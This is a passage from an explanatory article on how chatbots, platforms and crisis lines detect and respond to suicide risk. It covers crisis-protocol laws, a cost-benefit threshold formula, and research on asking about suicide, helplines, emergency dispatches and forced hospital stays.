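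A test by Mpathic, which advises AI developers on safety for pay, also found that models handle explicit risk better than subtle risk. Fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall on suicide, and GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies. Both tests judge what a chatbot writes to invented users, so neither measures the precision or recall of the software that triggers a banner or an alert.

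### Laws that require a crisis protocol

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run "companion chatbots" to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include sending users who express either a message referring them to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol on their websites, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. ChatGPT probably fits that description, given how people such as Rottenberg have used it. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025.

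Neither law requires the company to tell a parent, a friend or the police. A chatbot that detected every crisis and displayed a hotline number each time could meet the duty to refer users even if nobody called the number.

From July 2027, companies covered by the California law must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. Like Meta's counts of referrals to emergency services, these totals will not show how many people were in danger. The companies must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define. A company might argue that a classifier qualifies if it agrees with clinicians who read the same messages. A stricter interpretation would require checking the classifier against users' own answers to well-tested questions, such as those on the Columbia scale.

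ChatGPT is well placed to ask such questions, but it may be asking teenagers fewer of them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, nearly all of its replies before August 2026 to serious prompts contained a question, often about the teenager's immediate safety, compared with only 13% afterwards.

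## What false alarms and misses cost, and where to set the threshold

ChatGPT may respond to signs of distress by showing a helpline number or alerting a parent, while Facebook may ask the police to visit. These responses need different amounts of evidence. A 2% chance that someone is in danger is reason enough to show them a helpline number, but probably not to send officers to their home.

### A rule for when to respond

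Let p be the probability that a person truly needs a response. B is the benefit of responding to someone who needs it, and C is the harm of responding to someone who doesn't, both compared with doing nothing. On average, responding gains

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose a helpline message helps a person who needs it 1,000 times as much as it harms a person who doesn't. Then C is 1, B is 1,000, and the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An unneeded police visit does more harm than an unneeded message. If that harm is one twentieth of the benefit of a needed visit, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

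If B is zero, the response doesn't help even the people who need it, so the sum is never positive. If B is negative, the response harms the people it was meant to help. In both cases, no level of accuracy in the detector can justify the response.

These ratios are invented and people will disagree about them, but anyone who sets a threshold is choosing a ratio, knowingly or not. Staff at the telehealth company Cerebral chose theirs explicitly, judging a missed crisis to be 20 times worse than a false alarm.

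A system's positive predictive value (PPV) can't always be used as p, because it averages over everyone flagged, and people just above the threshold are less likely than average to be true cases. If 100 flagged people each have a 30% chance of needing a visit and another 100 each have a 2% chance, the PPV is 16%, even though the second hundred fall below the 4.8% needed to justify a visit. p must also be the probability that someone needs the particular response being considered. In the invented website example at the start, 12% of flagged users had suicidal thoughts. If one in ten of those users was in immediate danger, the figure to compare with the police threshold would be 1.2%.

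### Asking about suicide

The mildest response is to ask the person about suicide, and research gives little support to the fear that asking could plant the idea. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies in which people answered questions about suicide or saw other material about it. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly afterwards, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower. The fall in thoughts was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults. It was measured by comparing people before and after, so some of it might have happened without the questions.

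A stricter test compares people who were asked with people who weren't. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues found eight such studies, which together showed no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, though they call for more trials with a low risk of bias. Repeated questions seem safe too. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* summarises a study of weekly screening in which higher-risk children who answered one week were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts the next. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.47), so a moderate rise remains possible.

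These participants had generally agreed to join a study. A pupil who is asked the same question because software flagged an essay also learns that someone is monitoring their work, and none of these results measure the effect of that. Still, asking seems to do little harm, which supports asking at a low threshold.

### Offering a helpline

Many services respond to a flag by listing crisis lines. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied how people react in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, which randomly assigned 39,450 new users of the peer-support app Koko to two versions of the app. Classifiers, helped by human moderators in uncertain cases, flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, and the app showed all 1,580 a list of crisis services.

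In one version, the app also asked users how likely they were to use those services. Only 21.8% said "very likely". The others could choose from a menu of concerns and read a short reply to each. Someone afraid that a helpline would call the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

About 41% of the flagged users answered a follow-up message, typically 11 hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of users offered the extra text said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others, or one more person for every 11 offered the text. Counting everyone who didn't reply as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person for every 23.

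The trial doesn't show whether listing crisis services helps, because both groups saw the list. It also relied on users' reports of whether they had sought help and did not measure whether they became safer. But it shows that a few sentences, which take almost no effort to add, can make a referral more useful.

Koko also asked flagged users whether the flag was right. About 66% confirmed they were in crisis, 18% said the software had misclassified them, and 17% said they had been writing about someone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected only about 10% of flags to be false, because the classifier's PPV was 90% against trained readers' labels. Some users may have denied a real crisis, since 41% of those who reported a misclassification and answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service.

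A difference in base rates is another possible explanation. The classifier's test figures imply that about a fifth of the test posts were crises, whereas the app flagged only 5.4% of users who posted. If sensitivity (64%) and specificity (98%) stayed the same, flagging 5.4% of people would mean a PPV of about 65%, almost exactly the share who confirmed a crisis. The match may be partly luck, because moderators checked uncertain posts and one user could write several posts.

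Evidence on what happens after people reach a helpline is encouraging but indirect. In the review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, nine studies of telephone crisis lines all reported less suicidal distress afterwards, though they measured it in different ways. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* cites a study of 988, the American crisis line launched in 2022, which found that suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were about 11% lower than the researchers predicted they would have been without it. That estimate depends on how accurate the prediction was.

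A mild response can also fail to prevent suicide attempts. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* reports on 102,709 veterans who had contacted a crisis line. Supportive letters sent afterwards were associated with more use of mental health care but not with fewer suicide attempts. B therefore depends on the goal, and for these letters it may be close to zero for preventing attempts but positive for increasing the use of care.

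### Sending emergency services

Counsellors at the 988 line's more than 200 local centres must contact emergency services as a last resort, when a suicide attempt is under way or when someone at imminent risk cannot or will not act to stay safe. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) analysed nearly two million calls to centres that reported data between 2019 and 2023, and found that counsellors sent emergency services in 2.0% of calls.

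Counsellors judged 66,209 calls to involve imminent risk. The caller agreed to the dispatch in 25.3% of these calls and did not agree in 24.8%. In another 8.4%, responders could not find the person. Dispatches without consent followed about 0.8% of all calls. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, the data don't show how often police officers went rather than paramedics.

Crisis centres apply different thresholds. In a 2007 sample of four centres in the network that became 988, the share of calls that led to an emergency dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some centres may have had more callers in danger, but a seventeenfold difference suggests that whether a caller was sent help depended partly on which centre answered. *Psychiatric diagnoses somatic disorders and emergency dispatches* reports a share of 10.9% on the Veterans Crisis Line, among contacts whom researchers could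 link to recent medical records.

Setting the threshold too high also leaves people in danger without help. When Mishara and colleagues monitored crisis calls in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 suicide attempts in progress, and counsellors sent help to only six. That finding led the network to write its rules on imminent risk. An attempt in progress is the clearest case for sending help, because the person may need medical treatment within minutes.

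The benefit of an emergency dispatch is much less certain for people who have not yet acted. *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025) describes interviews with 40 veterans who had received a dispatch. They said that contacting the line had connected them with care and may have saved their lives. They also described police behaviour that felt hostile and might have stopped them from contacting the line again. The interviews included only survivors willing to talk to researchers, so people with the best and worst outcomes may be missing.

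*Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches* (2025) found that 85.9% of veterans who had used the veterans' behavioural health services in the previous year used them in the month after a dispatch, as did 62.2% of those who had not. Getting care is a good sign, but it isn't a measure of survival. According to the grant record for *A Multi-Method Examination of Veteran Crisis Line Emergency Dispatches*, its planned analyses are the first to link dispatches with outcomes such as suicide deaths. Crisis lines have therefore been sending emergency services for years without a good estimate of B.

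C can be very large. 988 Lifeline (2024) requires counsellors to learn that encounters between police and people in crisis can end in injury or death, and that police discriminate against some groups. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* reports that 21% of deaths involving police in December 2022 data concerned someone with a mental illness or substance use disorder. It compares this with the 5% or less of the population who have a serious and persistent mental illness, but that category is much narrower, so the comparison overstates the extra risk.

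Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Problem With 988* that crisis lines should stop all interventions without consent. They draw on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews, including accounts of police violence and lasting distress. Their report is advocacy, and its sample can't show how common such harm is. Drapeau told CBS News that he doubted crisis lines could abolish involuntary interventions, because someone injured in an attempt during a call needs a response.

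### Forced hospital stays

Doctors tend to hospitalise the people who seem most ill, so comparing them with the people released is a poor way to tell whether hospital helps. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025), in *A Danger to Self and Others*, avoided this problem using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone arrives at an emergency department there for an involuntary evaluation, the next free doctor takes the case, so which doctor a patient gets is close to random within a given hospital and shift.

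Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025) reports that the doctors' hospitalisation rates vary from 64% of the people they evaluate near the low end to 93% near the high end. Suppose one doctor hospitalises 700 of 1,000 patients and 11 of the 1,000 die, while another hospitalises 900 of 1,000 similar patients and 13 die. The 200 additional stays would have led to two additional deaths, or one per 100 stays. The researchers used a statistical version of this comparison across 424 doctors.

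In cases where doctors would disagree about whether to hospitalise someone, a forced stay raised the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. It raised the chance of a violent-crime charge by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 3.3%. Emanuel and colleagues also found that hospitalisation lowered people's earnings and made those who had not recently used a homeless shelter more likely to use one. They found no meaningful improvement in outpatient care or in whether people took their medication.

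The estimate measures the net effect of hospitalising this whole group, which is what the decision rule uses. It doesn't show that B is negative for everyone. Hospitalisation may have saved some patients, but if so, it must have caused more than one additional death per 100 stays among the rest.

In a guide to common questions about the study, the researchers estimate that such judgment calls make up about 43% of evaluations. The results do not apply to patients whom every doctor would hospitalise, to people under 18 or over 64, or to repeat evaluations. Results may differ in other counties, and Allegheny hospitalises an unusually high share of people. The deaths include accidental overdoses, so the death figure isn't an estimate of suicide alone.

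The method also assumes that doctors affect these outcomes only by deciding whether to hospitalise. Doctors who release more people might also be better at calming them or planning their care, which would make hospitalisation look more harmful than it is. The researchers tested this assumption. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who at first doubted the result, told MindSite News that he could find no flaw that would explain it (*In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good*).

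Police officers started 22.5% of the referrals, too few for a reliable separate estimate, which makes it harder to judge systems such as Facebook's and Gaggle's, whose alerts can bring police to the door. But if a flag leads to a forced hospital stay that some doctors would not approve, Allegheny's results give reason to doubt that the stay will help. Welle told MindSite News that abolishing involuntary hospitalisation would be a "tragic conclusion", and that the county should instead use it less in uncertain cases.

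### Costs beyond the single case

A visit to one person can affect what many others are willing to write. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that it would lead to a forced hospital stay. Of the Koko users who named a reason for not using a crisis line, 42.5% said they didn't want the police called. Nobody has measured how many people stay silent because of these fears.

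If each response, needed or not, also does harm D by discouraging other people from confiding, the threshold becomes (C + D) / (C + B). With C at 1, B at 20 and D at 1, it rises from 4.8% to 9.5%. A system can reduce D by getting consent in advance, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact does, or by stating plainly when it will alert someone. Leigh and colleagues object that 988 advertises itself as confidential without mentioning that it can send help against a caller's wishes. A caller who learns this only when an officer arrives may warn others not to call.

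False alarms also wear out the people who check them. For example, if reviewers receive 100 flags a day, of which 20 are true, and recognise 90% of the true ones, they find 18. Suppose a lower threshold then brings 400 flags a day, of which 25 are true. If the hurried reviewers now recognise only 60% of the true ones, they find 15, so the more sensitive software has led to more misses.

Error rates and the harm errors do can both differ between groups. The depression model trained on White Facebook users' posts worked poorly for Black users, and a suicide detector with the same weakness would miss more Black people in danger. A false alarm could also do them more harm if police treat them worse. Suppose the harm of an unneeded visit is one twentieth of the benefit of a needed one for one group, and one fifth for another. The thresholds would then be 4.8% and 16.7%. Using a separate threshold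 for each race would be hard to defend and would leave more people in the second group without help. Sending a mental-health team instead of police could lower C for everyone.

The person deciding may also face different consequences from the person in distress. Aftab says fear of liability pushes doctors towards hospitalisation. A doctor can be blamed if a patient dies by suicide the day after being released, but is less likely to be blamed if the suicide happens three months after a forced stay. A school or technology company has a similar reason to pass every worrying message to the police, since the family will suffer most of the harm from an unneeded visit.

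### Weighing a death against false alarms

The main argument for a low threshold is that a death is permanent and devastates the people left behind, while most false alarms cause temporary upset. On this view, even a thousand unneeded visits are justified if they save one life.

That is reasonable if the visits save the life. B is the value of a life multiplied by the chance that the response prevents the death. If an unneeded response does one ten-thousandth as much harm as a death, the threshold depends only on how often the response saves people who would otherwise die.

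| Deaths the response prevents | Benefit compared with harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |
| 1 in 500 | 20 times as large | 4.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Equal | 50% |
| None | No benefit | Never worthwhile |

Deaths are also rare even among people with serious suicidal thoughts. *Suicide Prevention* (US Government Accountability Office, 2026) reports that about 14.3 million adults and 2.6 million adolescents had such thoughts in 2024, while just over 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. Even if everyone who died had such thoughts first, that is about one death a year for every 345 people with serious suicidal thoughts, or 0.3%. Detecting these thoughts perfectly would therefore justify a response with a threshold of 0.1%, but not one with a threshold of 4.8%.

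Toomey defended Facebook's system by arguing that a promising response should not have to wait for proof. This is a good argument for a low threshold when the response is mild, because a mild response does little harm if it doesn't work. The argument is much weaker for forced hospital stays in uncertain cases, because the best available estimate suggests that these stays lead to more deaths.

### Asking before acting

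A service can often avoid guessing by setting a low threshold for asking a question and a high one for anything more forceful. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* gives some support for this. Its model, which read people's written answers, missed much of the information about suicidal thoughts until the researchers added an explicit question about them.

Of 1,000 flagged users of the invented website, 120 have suicidal thoughts. If 60% of those 120 say yes when asked, and 2% of the others do, about 90 people say yes, and 72 of them, or 80%, are true cases. A counsellor can then ask about plans and timing, and the answers are much better grounds for a decision than the original post. The person can also say what kind of help they would accept.

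The other 910 say no, but 48 of them, about 5%, have suicidal thoughts. That is still some 35 times the website's base rate, so a denial does not rule out suicidal thoughts. It does not prove concealment either, since 19 in 20 of those who say no are telling the truth. Leaving a helpline number and asking again later would suit both those who are telling the truth and those who are not.

How a clinician words a question about suicidal thoughts may affect how many people say yes. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that doctors' questions bias patients' answers, and tests whether patients are more likely to say no when the question is phrased to expect it, as in "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" Clinicians also often don't ask. The researchers found questions about suicidal thoughts in only 82 of the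 319 recorded visits they screened.

Asking works best when the answer doesn't automatically set off something the person fears. If every yes brings the police, people have a strong reason to say no. Someone must also be ready to respond to a yes, and the person must be able to reply. Someone who describes an attempt in progress and then stops replying could die while others wait for an answer.
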